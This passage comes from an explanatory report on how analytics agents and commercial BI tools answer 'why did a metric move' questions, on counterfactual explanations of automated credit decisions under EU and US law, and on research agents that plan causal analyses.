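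This suggests that deciding what to compare is the hard part, but GPT-6 Astra does not fit the pattern. It was the best model at repairs, yet it scored only 62–94% on the questions that named the comparison, depending on how the researchers organised its work. The two parts of *ACED* also differ in other ways. The questions that named the comparison had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half right, and the agent could observe every variable. The repair worlds had hidden causes, and the agent had to find a good setting among thousands. Some of the gap in scores must come from these differences, and the script's success suggests that a good part of the repair work is plain search.

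For the published studies, the questions normally mention the outcome and the treatment, and GPT-5.3 identified the outcome correctly 96% of the time and the treatment 87% of the time. The same questions usually don't mention which variables to adjust for, and the model got those right 71% of the time. The difference is smaller than in *ACED*, but it also suggests that agents do worse on the parts of a problem that the person asking hasn't specified.

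A question's rung is therefore a poor guide to how likely an agent is to get it wrong. Whether the effect is identifiable is a much better guide to where agents overclaim, and software can check this once someone supplies a causal graph. How much the manager leaves unspecified probably matters a great deal too, but no test has yet isolated it by giving agents the same data with questions that differ only in how much they specify.

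A company with a few past experiments could run that comparison itself. It would give the agent the records from before an experiment and ask "do the calls work?", then, in a new session with the same records, ask for the difference in renewal rates between phoning everyone and phoning no one. If the agent does well only on the second question, the company should have it agree on the estimand with the manager before starting the analysis. If it does badly on both, the problem is more likely to be the data, the graph or the agent's method.

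## What deployed analytics agents answer when asked why a metric moved

When asked why a metric moved, most commercial analytics agents compute a metric decomposition and present its largest pieces, such as a region or a customer type, as the explanation.

### A conversion rate that falls while purchases rise

Suppose an online shop starts an advertising campaign at the beginning of week 2. A visitor "converts" if she buys something.

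| | Week 1 visitors | Week 1 purchases | Week 2 visitors | Week 2 purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 5,000 | 500 (10%) |
| New | 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 15,000 | 300 (2%) |
| All | 10,000 | 600 (6%) | 20,000 | 800 (4%) |

The conversion rate falls from 6% to 4%. We can split the fall into a part that comes from the mix of visitors and a part that comes from the rates within each group:

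change in rate = Σ (change in share × old rate) + Σ (new share × change in rate)

Returning visitors fall from 50% to 25% of the total, and new visitors rise from 50% to 75%. The first sum is −0.25 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = −2 percentage points. The second is zero because neither group's rate changed. The whole fall therefore comes from the change in visitor mix, while purchases rise from 600 to 800.

This is useful to know. A manager who saw only the 6% and the 4% might have sent engineers to look for a fault in the checkout. But she still can't tell whether to continue the campaign, because the same table fits at least three accounts of week 2:

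| What happened | Purchases without the campaign | Effect on purchases | Effect on the conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ads brought the 10,000 extra visitors | 600 | +200 | −2 points |
| A newspaper article brought them, and the ads did nothing | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| The article brought them, and the campaign's confusing new home page cut new visitors' rate from 3% to 2% | 950 | −150 | −0.75 points |

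If the ads brought the extra visitors, they lowered the conversion rate and raised purchases, so the manager also has to decide which of the two she cares about.

The shop can't use the records to separate the campaign's effect from that of anything else that began in week 2, because no visitor in them experienced one without the other. Running the campaign in a random half of the country's towns would give the shop a fair comparison. A one-week experiment still wouldn't show whether new visitors come back later to buy, or whether a larger budget would keep attracting visitors who convert at 2%.

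### What the products compute

Krishnan and Wu (2026), in *Conversational analytics in BigQuery brings trusted agentic reasoning to everyone*, describe what happens when a user asks Google's agent what drove a change. The agent runs "root-cause analysis" with a function called AI.KEY_DRIVERS. According to Google Cloud's *The AI.KEY_DRIVERS function*, this subtracts each segment's old total from its new one. It also calculates an "unexpected difference", the gap between the segment's new total and the total it would have had if it had grown by the same factor as the rest of the data. For purchases in the example, the formulas give:

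| Segment | Week 1 | Week 2 | Difference | "Expected" in week 2 | Unexpected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 | −1,000 |
| New | 100 | 300 | +200 | 100 | +200 |

Returning visitors bought as much as before, yet the output shows them 1,000 purchases below expectation because purchases by new visitors tripled. A language model given only this output could easily infer that the campaign had driven away regular customers.

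The function handles only totals, so for the conversion rate the shop would need a related tool that accepts ratios, which Google Cloud's *Contribution analysis overview* describes. Google calls the two sets of data being compared "test" and "control", as if they came from an experiment, but they can be two months or two countries. In Google's example, liquor sales in Iowa rose 6.3% from the first half of 2024 to the second, and sales of "temporary & specialty packages" more than doubled. These are probably holiday gift sets, so some of the rise may be due to Christmas, which is not one of the segments.

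Microsoft's Power BI, a tool for making charts and reports, has a menu option called "Explain the decrease". According to Microsoft's *Apply insights in Power BI to explain fluctuations in visuals*, the software breaks the metric down by every other column and looks for the categories whose share of the total changed most. If sales rose by 55% in every category, country and customer type, it would find nothing to explain the rise. A price cut on the whole range could have this effect, so the method can miss a cause that affects every group equally.

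Microsoft's guide also contains an error. In one illustration, sales of computers and home appliances grow by 63% and sales of TV and audio by only 23%, but the suggested explanation is "particularly strong sales for Computers and TV and Audio". Though presumably a slip, it shows how natural a wrong explanation can sound next to correct figures.

In Amazon's QuickSight, a question that starts with "why" triggers a contribution analysis, which names up to four "key drivers", according to AWS's *New analytical questions available in Amazon QuickSight Q*. When asked why enrolment dropped in a sample dataset, the software pointed to the autumn semester, and further questions showed that third-year students made up much of the drop. That narrows the search but doesn't explain why those students stayed away. QuickSight can run the same analysis on an unusual value, according to AWS's *Using contribution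 analysis for key drivers*. Snowflake's Top Insights function uses a decision tree to find segments where a metric behaves differently.

*Key Driver Analysis*, from another analytics vendor, GoodData, describes an assistant that uses a similar method to answer questions such as "Why did my total sales drop last month?" Methods that examine one column at a time can count the same change twice. If all the new visitors in the example used phones, such a method would credit 200 extra purchases to new visitors and the same 200 to phones. GoodData's *Find What Drives Your Metrics* acknowledges this problem and leaves an analyst to assign the credit.

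Some agents don't attempt explanations. In its guide to the Fabric data agent, Microsoft lists "What is the root cause of our sales spike?" as out of scope, and in an older version it also stated that the agent did no causal inference. When the agent left preview, Microsoft's overview stopped listing the inability to explain as a limitation, but it describes no new method for finding causes, and the agent still works by turning questions into read-only queries. The agent also returns at most 25 rows and may base follow-up answers on those rows alone. If a company has 40 regions, the agent could miss the one where renewals fell.

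Snowflake's technical and marketing pages differ even more. According to the technical page, *Cortex Analyst*, the product of that name answers only questions that SQL can resolve, which excludes "What trends do you observe?". Cortex Analyst is part of Snowflake Intelligence, a larger agent that can also search documents. The marketing page, *The “Why” Opportunity*, presents this larger agent as a way for any business user to ask "why" and get a trusted answer in seconds. Documents can supply causes that tables lack, as they did when OpenAI's agent found the logging fault. Snowflake doesn't explain how its agent would check such a cause.

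### More queries on the same data

Databricks calls Genie's slower, multi-query mode "Agent mode". In *Introducing Genie Agent Mode*, Sun describes how the agent handled a question about a rise in reopened support cases in December 2025. It confirmed the rise, compared customers, products, categories and teams, and checked for a seasonal pattern. After eight queries, it named an increase in bug-related cases and the performance of a regional second-level support team as the main contributors.

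Counting is enough to show that bugs accounted for 27 of the 76 reopened cases, but blaming the team's performance is a causal claim. Second-level teams usually get the harder cases, so this team might have had many reopened cases however well it worked. The agent would need to compare it with other teams on similar cases, and Sun mentions no such comparison. A manager who believed the report could reprimand the people who handle the hardest bugs.

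Agent mode uses the same data as the ordinary mode, according to Databricks' *Agent mode in Genie spaces*. Extra queries can rule out explanations that would show up in those data, such as a seasonal pattern, but they can't reveal a confounder that nobody recorded. Metabase, which sells a competing product, points out that a small mistake in an early step affects all the later ones, and that readers find a fluent multi-step account more convincing than a single wrong number.

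A Google demonstration contains a mistake of this sort. In *Agentic analytics with the Data Agent Kit*, Nelson (2026) asks an agent why a shop's average order value fell from about $110 to $103 in January while total revenue stayed flat. The agent finds that ordinary orders still average about $110, but a new wholesale channel has orders of about $75, 92% of which used a 25% discount code. Nelson concludes that "Nothing declined" and that the code brought in many low-priced orders.

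His figures are inconsistent with that. If the shop had 10,000 orders in December, for revenue of $1.1 million, it needed about 10,680 orders in January to earn the same at $103 an order. If wholesale orders averaged $75 and all others $110, wholesale orders were 20% of the January total. That leaves about 8,540 ordinary orders, a fall of roughly 15%.

The fall could be the usual quiet month after Christmas. Or existing customers may have opened wholesale accounts to get the discount, in which case the code cost the shop money on orders it would have received anyway. All 100 wholesale accounts were new, and the agent could have checked whether their addresses matched those of older customers. But the director had asked only about the average order value, and the agent stopped investigating once the mix explained it.

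### Warnings about causes, and the use of experiments

Most of these companies describe their decompositions in causal terms, and few add a warning:

| Feature | How the company describes it | Caution about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud: AI.KEY_DRIVERS | Finds segments that "cause" significant changes | None |
| Microsoft: Power BI insights | Lets users "discover the cause" | None |
| AWS: key drivers | Helps answer "What happened to cause this anomaly?" | None |
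| Snowflake: Top Insights | Finds the dimensions with "the most influence" on a metric | Only a general notice that results may be inaccurate or biased and need human review |
| Databricks: Agent mode | Gathers "enough evidence" for a full answer | None |
| GoodData: Key Driver Analysis | Identifies "key drivers of change" | Users should follow up with root cause analysis to confirm the cause |

An experienced analyst probably reads "driver" as a trade term for a segment that moved a lot. But the companies advertise these features to people without that experience. Team 400 (2026), a consultancy, reports that people trust the Power BI feature too much, and it tells every client that the feature explains correlation, not causation. It gives no figures to support this, and it benefits when clients feel they need advice.

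An agent would need little new technology to use the results of an experiment. If the company stores the results of its renewal-call experiment in a table, the agent can compare the two groups with one query. It first has to find the experiment and use it instead of a decomposition. Google Cloud's *Conversational analytics overview* lists nine special functions its agent can call, including forecasting and AI.KEY_DRIVERS, but none for estimating the effect of an action. Neither Google nor Databricks describes a step in which the agent checks for a relevant experiment.

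Xu and colleagues write that OpenAI's in-house agent at first couldn't select the data for a particular experiment, because the filter had to match an exact string defined elsewhere in the company's systems. Storing the correct filter in the agent's memory solved the problem. So at least one deployed agent does work with experimental data, although Xu and colleagues don't report whether it looks for experiments when someone asks why a metric moved.

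### Which mechanism changed

In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) at Amazon give a causal meaning to the question of why a metric moved. They start from a causal graph and treat each variable as having its own mechanism, the probability distribution of that variable given its direct causes. They assume that the graph stays the same and that one mechanism can change without affecting the others. The question is then how much each mechanism's change contributed to the change in the metric.

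To answer it, they estimate every mechanism twice, once from the old data and once from the new. They then replace the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and calculate how much the metric changes at each step.

In the shop example, a simple graph has one arrow, from the type of visitor to the purchase. The two mechanisms are the mix of visitors and the conversion rates of the two types. Only the mix changed, so it gets the whole fall of 2 points, as in the decomposition. Now suppose that the rate for returning visitors had also fallen, from 10% to 8%. The overall rate in week 2 would be 3.5%, a fall of 2.5 points, and each mechanism's contribution would depend on which one we replaced first:

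| Order | Contribution of the mix | Contribution of the rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 6% to 4%: −2.0 points | 4% to 3.5%: −0.5 points |
| Rates first | 5% to 3.5%: −1.5 points | 6% to 5%: −1.0 points |
| Average | −1.75 points | −0.75 points |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide winnings among players. They always add up to the total change, and a mechanism that makes no difference in any order gets zero. They are a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but no experiment could show that the mix was responsible for 1.75 points of the change.

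Replacing a mechanism is a kind of intervention, so this method is on rung 2. The ordinary decomposition is on rung 1. Both can produce the same −2 points, but only the causal method comes with a graph that somebody can dispute.

The graph can change the answer completely. Suppose complaints rose while usage and renewals fell, and only usage directly affects renewals. If complaints reduce usage, and the relation between them hasn't changed, the method attributes the whole fall in renewals to complaints. If low usage leads to complaints instead, it attributes the whole fall to usage. The company would fix bugs in the first case and perhaps offer training in the second.

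Budhathoki and colleagues state that the Shapley values can't be identified from the data unless the causal graph can, and that the effect of a wrong graph needs more research. Five years later, *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still starts from "a correctly assumed causal graph".

Two samples from an unchanged mechanism will differ slightly by chance, so Budhathoki and colleagues first test whether each mechanism changed. In their simulations, where the graph was always correct, the attributions were very close to the true values when the fitted model had the right form, but with a more flexible type of model, the errors grew as the changes got larger.

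They also applied the method to the income difference between men and women in 1994 US census data. Nearly all of the difference came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education had different occupations. The graph included only two of the 14 recorded attributes besides income, so an omitted common cause could have distorted this result. Even if the result is right, it doesn't explain why the occupations differed.

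In the shop example, an agent using this method could likewise report that the mechanism behind the mix of visitors had changed, but not that the campaign had changed it. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) distinguishes attribution from estimating the effect of a treatment. An analyst estimates an effect by comparing similar units, and would find no difference here because visitors of the same type convert at the same rate in both weeks. Attribution measures how much of the total change passed through each mechanism. It can direct the manager to the right part of the business, but she still has to find out what happened there.

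### Why "diagnostic" is not a rung

Vendors often use a different ladder from Pearl's, with four steps: descriptive, diagnostic, predictive and prescriptive. Amplitude, which sells software for analysing how people use websites and apps, tested its own Global Agent on these four tasks and published the scores in February 2026. The table adds the rungs of some of its sample questions:

| Task | Score | Sample question | Rung |
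|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: what happened? | 80% | How does revenue break down by plan? | 1 |
| Diagnostic: why did it happen? | 76% | Why did weekly active users drop 8% last week? | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Predictive: what will happen? | 63% | Which users are most likely to churn in the next 30 days? | 1 |
| Prescriptive: what should we do? | 50% | What changes to onboarding would most improve activation rates? | 2 |

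"Diagnostic" describes a work task. Like the question about April's renewals, the one about the 8% drop could be on any of the three rungs, depending on what the person wants to know. The predictive task also covers more than one rung. Forecasting who will leave is on rung 1, but another of Amplitude's predictive questions, about the likely impact of an onboarding experiment, is on rung 2.

Amplitude also orders its tasks differently from Pearl. It ranks them by complexity and puts forecasting above explaining, while Pearl puts forecasts on the bottom rung and "Why?" on the top one. Because Amplitude's steps don't correspond to Pearl's rungs, the steady fall in scores from 80% to 50% can't be evidence that higher rungs are harder.

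Amplitude produced the scores by asking the agent representative questions and having a language model judge the answers against human-written criteria. Each score is the share of answers that "captured the desired insight". For a diagnostic question, a good answer checks that the change is real, looks for drivers across segments and channels, considers faults in the data and presents one or a few likely factors. It also admits when the data show no clear cause, which is a form of abstention. These requirements are sensible, but an agent could meet them with a careful decomposition, without a causal graph or a comparison with an experiment. Amplitude also doesn't explain how it knew the true cause of each change, if it did. The 76% therefore can't be read as the share of causes that the agent got right.

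Amplitude doesn't state how many questions it asked. The overall score was 76%, while the simple average of the four scores is 67%. If the overall score counts every question equally, predictive and prescriptive questions made up less than a third of the test.

The company has an interest in the result. It claims that other agents can't match its agent's diagnostic performance, but it publishes no diagnostic scores for them. It does report that its own agent scored 50% on prescriptive questions, which it might have left out if the test were purely promotional.

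Amplitude also published eight questions with high-scoring answers, and none of the questions is about why something happened. When asked which marketing campaigns were bringing in the highest-value customers, the agent answered paid search, with revenue of $170.12 per user. This is an association, and a shop that raised its search budget because of it could be making the mistake that eBay's experiments revealed. In another answer, the agent attributed a mid-December dip to "seasonal patterns or holiday behavior" after looking at only 90 days of data, which is too short a period to compare one December with another.

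### How little is public

Very little public evidence shows how often deployed agents explain a change correctly. There appears to be no independent field study comparing their explanations with experiments or later investigations, and no survey of how often staff acted on a wrong one. Companies mostly publish demonstrations and scores that outsiders can't interpret. Snowflake, for instance, reports that Toyota Motor Europe's agent reached 87% "business accuracy" in a controlled evaluation, but doesn't define the term or state how many of the questions were about causes. Kolli and colleagues' study of the online marketplace's agent is more informative, but they tested the agent against experts' requirements, not known causes.

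Companies may not know the error rate themselves. A wrong revenue total will eventually conflict with the accounts, but there is no similar record to check a wrong reason against, and events can seem to confirm it. Suppose the ads did bring the shop's extra visitors, and the manager cancels them because conversion fell. The conversion rate will probably return to 6%, so the decision will look right even though the shop now makes 200 fewer sales a week.

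## Explaining an automated decision or the agent's own answer

A company may never find out whether an agent gave the right reason for a fall in renewals. It can check explanations of its own software's decisions much more easily, because it can run the software again.

### One refused customer

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a short program and refuses anyone who scores below 480:

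score = 300 + 8 × recorded income in thousands of euros − 60 × missed payments on record

One applicant has a recorded income of €24,000 and one missed payment. She scores 300 + 192 − 60 = 432, so the lender refuses her. To find out whether a higher recorded income would have changed the decision, the lender can enter 30 in place of 24 and run the program again. The new score is 480, which is just enough. A clean payment record would also have been enough, giving her a score of 492 with her original recorded income.

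This is a counterfactual question about a single case, but the lender can answer it without running an experiment or resorting to bounds. The program is a structural causal model with one equation, which the lender wrote, and the log contains every input, so the lender has no background factors to infer. The lender has to keep the version of the program that made the decision, the inputs as they were that day, and any random numbers the program drew.

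Rerunning the program can't show whether she would have repaid the loan if she had earned €30,000. She never got the loan, so nobody knows whether she would have repaid it even on her actual income. The lender also has no records of borrowers like her, because the program refuses everyone with her income and a missed payment.

Suppose 90% of borrowers with an income of €30,000 and one missed payment repay. If extra money is what lets people keep up with the instalments, the applicant's chance of repaying on that income would also have been about 90%. But perhaps people with steady jobs tend both to earn more and to repay, and the money itself makes no difference. Her chance would then have been the same as on €24,000, a repayment rate the lender has never observed. The records are consistent with both explanations. The lender could run an experiment, lending to applicants like her and topping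 up the income of a random half, but this would measure only the effect on the group, and a gift of money may not have the same effect as a better job.

The answer to "Would my score have been higher if I had earned more?" depends on her life as well as on the program. If she missed the payment because she was short of money, a higher income would have prevented that, and her score would have been 540. The rerun gave 480 because it changed her income but kept the missed payment.

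### EU data protection law

If a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

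The Court of Justice held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an account of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the agency considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

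An explanation of how different data would have changed the result is a counterfactual about the program. Our lender could meet this standard by telling the applicant that a recorded income of €30,000 or a clean payment record would have been enough. The lender would not have to show that she would have defaulted.

The right is meant to let people contest decisions, and the counterfactual about the program helps with only some objections. An applicant who learns that the missed payment was decisive can object if the record is wrong. To argue that one missed payment is a poor predictor of default, she needs evidence about borrowers, which rerunning the program can't provide.

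A rerun can also show that an explanation is false. If the method Dun & Bradstreet described gives the customer a good score, it can't be the method that led to the refusal. The Court held that the agency would have to explain such a difference between the score and the refusal.

### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness or evaluates workers' performance. A person whom such a decision seriously affects can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (*Article 86*, current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right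 can also cover a decision that a loan officer makes after seeing a score.

In that case, the system's "role" could mean its place in the procedure, such as that the officer sees the score before deciding. It could also mean the difference the score made, which depends on whether the officer would have refused the loan without it. Article 86 doesn't specify which meaning applies. Nobody can rerun the officer's decision without the score, so a lender that wants to be able to explain what difference it made could have officers write down a provisional decision before they see it.

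Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, the date given for Chapter IX in the amended list that Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* summarises the change as a delay of the obligations for Annex III systems to December 2027, which could be read as including Article 86. The delay covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

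It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2, 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 but didn't. Until a court or regulator settles this, a company is safer assuming that the right applies.

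### Refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she didn't reach the qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, if the refusal was based on a scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

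The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose that in our lender's case these people average 232 points for income and lose 50 for missed payments:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Gap | Her score if this factor matched the average |
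|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 192 | 232 | 40 | 472, refused |
| Missed payments | −60 | −50 | 10 | 442, refused |

Income is the main reason by this method, but raising her income to the average would not have changed the decision, while removing her one missed payment would have. Because there are only two factors, the lender would probably list both, but the applicant still wouldn't learn that changing either one alone could have been enough, or how large the change had to be. She can learn from the US notice which factors hurt her most compared with other people, but she would need the account that the Court of Justice described to learn what would have changed her own result.

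### When the duties reach an analytics agent

None of these duties applies when a manager asks why renewals fell in April, because the answer is not a decision about a person. A list of customers to phone uses personal data, but a call before a renewal date would hardly count as a legal or similarly significant effect.

If the company lets the agent decide who may pay in instalments, the GDPR rules would apply if a refusal affects the customer seriously enough. Regulation B could also apply to American customers, since a right to defer payment can count as credit. The GDPR rules could still apply if a colleague takes the final step. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

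Article 86 is also likely to come up in employment decisions. Suppose an agent ranks support staff by the number of cases that customers reopen, and a manager dismisses the lowest-ranked person. Article 86 could apply if the system was intended for evaluating workers. A general tool for querying sales data is not on the Annex III list, so a company should check what its staff use the agent for as well as what the vendor sells it for.

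An agent might also explain a decision that another program made, such as refusing an application. It should take the reasons from the logged inputs and a rerun of that program. If the language model composes them from the applicant's file instead, it may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

Adding rungs to these legal texts would not make the duties much clearer. "Would a higher recorded income have changed the decision?" and "Would she have repaid if she had earned more?" are both on rung 3 because each concerns one case and supposes something contrary to fact. Yet the lender can answer the first in a second and may never be able to answer the second. A duty would be clearer if it specified whether the question is about the program or the world, and which inputs may change and which stay fixed. For words such as "role" and "principal reason", a rung label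 might show whether a reason must have made a difference to the result, but the question "would the result have been different?" shows this too, in words applicants can understand.

### Why the agent gave its answer

Suppose the agent tells the manager that the March price rise caused April's fall in renewals, and she asks how it reached that conclusion. The company can look at the log, rerun the agent with altered inputs or, if it has access, change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's hierarchy to sort out which claims such evidence can support. Its main example is a language model refusing a harmful request.

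| Rung | Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activations recorded while the model refuses some prompts and complies with others | Someone can predict refusal from the activations at this layer | This layer produces the refusal |
| 2 | Refusal rates after researchers overwrite the activations | Changing them here changes refusals under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the change will work on new kinds of attack |
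| 3 | For one prompt that got past the safeguards, a change that would have led to refusal | The change would have worked in this run | It would work for other prompts |

The difference between rungs 1 and 2 matters in practice. Joshi and colleagues describe research on BERT, an older language model, in which a simple classifier could read parts of speech from the model's activations. When other researchers removed this information, the model predicted words almost as well as before, so it apparently made little use of the information.

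The agent's log may record that it opened a memo about the price rise and then blamed the price, but the agent might have blamed the price anyway. To test this, the company could run the agent 20 times with the memo and 20 times without it. If the agent blamed the price in 18 runs with the memo and five without, the memo affects its answer. Changing the model's activations could show which internal signals matter, but companies that rent a commercial model usually can't do this.

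Researchers often describe such evidence too strongly. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the inner workings of models and found that roughly half could suggest more than the methods had shown. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how they assigned verbs to rungs. They put "encodes" on rung 3, for example, although many researchers may use it to mean only that a classifier can read the information.

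Joshi and colleagues are also too pessimistic about some rung 3 questions. In another of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have produced if its activations at layer 5 had been those for "The Colosseum is in". An engineer can answer this by inserting the Colosseum activations, letting the network finish and reading the result. Joshi and colleagues hold that overwriting the activations is not enough, because a counterfactual also needs a structural causal model, but the network's own code and weights are such a model. Their warning does apply to a broader claim, such as that layer 5 encodes location, because nothing in the code defines a variable called "location".

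### When a rerun answers the counterfactual

A language model generates its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It normally picks each token at random according to a list of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model is close to deterministic, so running it on a different prompt shows what it would have answered if it had been given that prompt instead.

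Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that reruns also answer the question when the temperature is above zero. Suppose the prompt was x and the answer was y. The probability that the answer would have been y\* if the prompt had been x\* is then:

P\*(Y\* = y\* | Y = y, X = x, X\* = x\*) = P(Y = y\* | X = x\*)

The right-hand side is simply how often the model answers y\* when someone gives it the prompt x\*. The counterfactual distribution has the same form as the observational one, and the actual answer, y, makes no difference. Beckers proves this under three conditions:

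- Each draw is truly random.
- The only change is to the prompt, and the new prompt differs from the actual one.
- Each token depends on the whole prompt and on everything the model has written so far.

The proof goes through the answer token by token. On Beckers's account, a draw shows only what happened under the conditions in which it was made. Changing the prompt changes those conditions for every token, so the actual draws give no information about the new answer. Each token, and therefore the whole answer, has its ordinary probability under the new prompt.

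The first condition is an idealisation, because computers normally use a deterministic program to generate numbers that look random. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a model names the price rise 30% of the time when the prompt is "Why did renewals fall?" and 40% of the time when it is "What changed before renewals fell?" The manager used the "why" prompt, and the model named the price rise. Would it have done so with the other prompt? Let u be a number that the computer draws between 0 and 1:

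| How the model chooses | Names the price rise after "Why…?" | Names it after "What changed…?" | Would it have named it after "What changed…?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | If u is below 0.3 | If u is below 0.4 | Certainly |
| Program B | If u is below 0.3 | If u is 0.6 or more | Certainly not |
| True randomness | 30% of the time | 40% of the time | 40% chance |

The company can't tell these three apart by rerunning the program, just as no experiment could separate the "no effect" and "reversal" models of the renewal calls. With a record of u and the program's code, the company could work out the answer for that one run. Beckers considers this the wrong way to interpret a language model. If the program took its random numbers from the clock, the counterfactual answer could depend on whether the manager asked on Tuesday or Wednesday, which has nothing to do with her question.

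Other researchers, including Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, keep the random numbers fixed in a way that favours alternative answers close to the actual one. This can make comparisons between models more efficient, but it requires control over how the model draws its tokens. Beckers points out that it suits explanation poorly, because explaining an answer well means finding small changes to the prompt that would have produced a very different one. A company that wants to know how its agent tends to behave also learns more from how often the agent gives each answer under ordinary sampling than from the outcome of one draw.

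An analytics agent's answer depends on the database as well as the prompt, so a fair rerun must use a copy of the tables and documents as they were during the original run. The change may also come partway through a run, for example if the company removes a memo that the agent opened at its fifth step. The first four steps had the same inputs either way, so on Beckers's general account they keep their actual results. The company should replay those steps from the log and let the agent draw new tokens only from the fifth step onwards.

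The manager could instead ask the agent what it would have answered without the memo. The reply is only more generated text, but Beckers suggests comparing such replies with what the model does when it is rerun. He cites a 2025 study in which Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar found that language models were still rather poor at explaining themselves through counterfactuals.

Even a perfect rerun provides information only about the agent. The company could edit the records to show no price increase, run the agent again and find that it now attributes the drop in renewals to a rival's new product. That would show that the price record affected the agent's answer, but not whether more customers would have renewed at the old price.

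## Writing the requirements for an agent: a worked example

Most commercial agents answer a "why" question by breaking the metric into segments. Researchers have built others that first identify the effect the user is asking about, then choose a method to estimate it. A designer can borrow from these agents, but none does everything the renewal-call example requires.

### Agents that plan a causal analysis

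*ORCA* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that estimates effects from a company's database. *OrcheCause Agent* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one that also takes causal knowledge from documents. A third agent, causalNLP's *Causal AI Scientist* (CAIS), works from a question, one dataset and a written description of the data.

ORCA sends each question either to a component that finds tables and writes SQL or to one that estimates effects. OrcheCause sorts questions into four groups: finding causal relations, explaining a result, explaining a causal method, and everything else, which it asks the user to rephrase. Neither agent separates intervention questions from counterfactual ones, so each would probably treat "Do the calls work?" and "How many renewals did the calls save?" the same way.

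ORCA's user has to supply the causal graph. OrcheCause builds one with a discovery algorithm, which must include every cause-effect pair that a language model finds in the user's documents. A false sentence in a memo could therefore add a false arrow to the graph, regardless of the data. Pairs from outside databases carry less weight. OrcheCause also drops highly correlated columns before it starts. In the renewal model, usage and calls have a correlation of 0.75, so a strict cutoff could remove the confounder.

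ORCA's language model chooses a method by picking settings for DoWhy, an open-source library that derives the estimand from the graph, estimates the effect and can test how robust the result is. In CAIS, a language model identifies the treatment, the outcome and the variables to adjust for. A fixed decision tree then chooses the method by checking, for example, whether the treatment was randomly assigned and whether the data include an instrument. CAIS runs prewritten code for that method, and a language model explains the result, its assumptions and its limitations.

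CAIS also tests a method's assumptions before using it, and if a test fails, it tries the next plausible method. But the most important assumptions often can't be tested. For an instrument, CAIS checks how strongly the instrument shifts the treatment, which doesn't show whether the instrument also affects the outcome in some other way. An agent that keeps trying methods until one passes may settle on the method with the fewest testable assumptions. *LLM Integration in Causal Analysis*, part of the CAIS documentation, includes a simplified version of the decision code. If no other design fits, the code selects the language model's "best observational method", and it has no branch for abstention.

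Users can correct ORCA at each step, and experts can override CAIS, but neither agent needs anyone's approval to give an answer. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argues that causal inference from observational data takes knowledge of the subject as well as skill in analysis. For the renewal calls, the staff who choose whom to phone have that knowledge. The company should therefore require a manager to approve the estimand and the head of the call team to approve the graph before the agent reports an effect.

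### What the evaluations found

Chung and colleagues tested ORCA on an invented online shop with 18 linked tables. Its estimates of average effects fell within the reference confidence interval 74.8% of the time. GPT-4o mini, the language model ORCA runs on, scored 13.0% on its own. ORCA reached 89.9% when given the correct SQL query, so fetching the wrong data probably caused many of its misses. The reported error sizes are less reliable because the maximum (1.2) is smaller than the average (1.6), which is impossible. Both systems received the correct causal graph, so the test doesn't show what ORCA does with a wrong graph or an effect that isn't identifiable.

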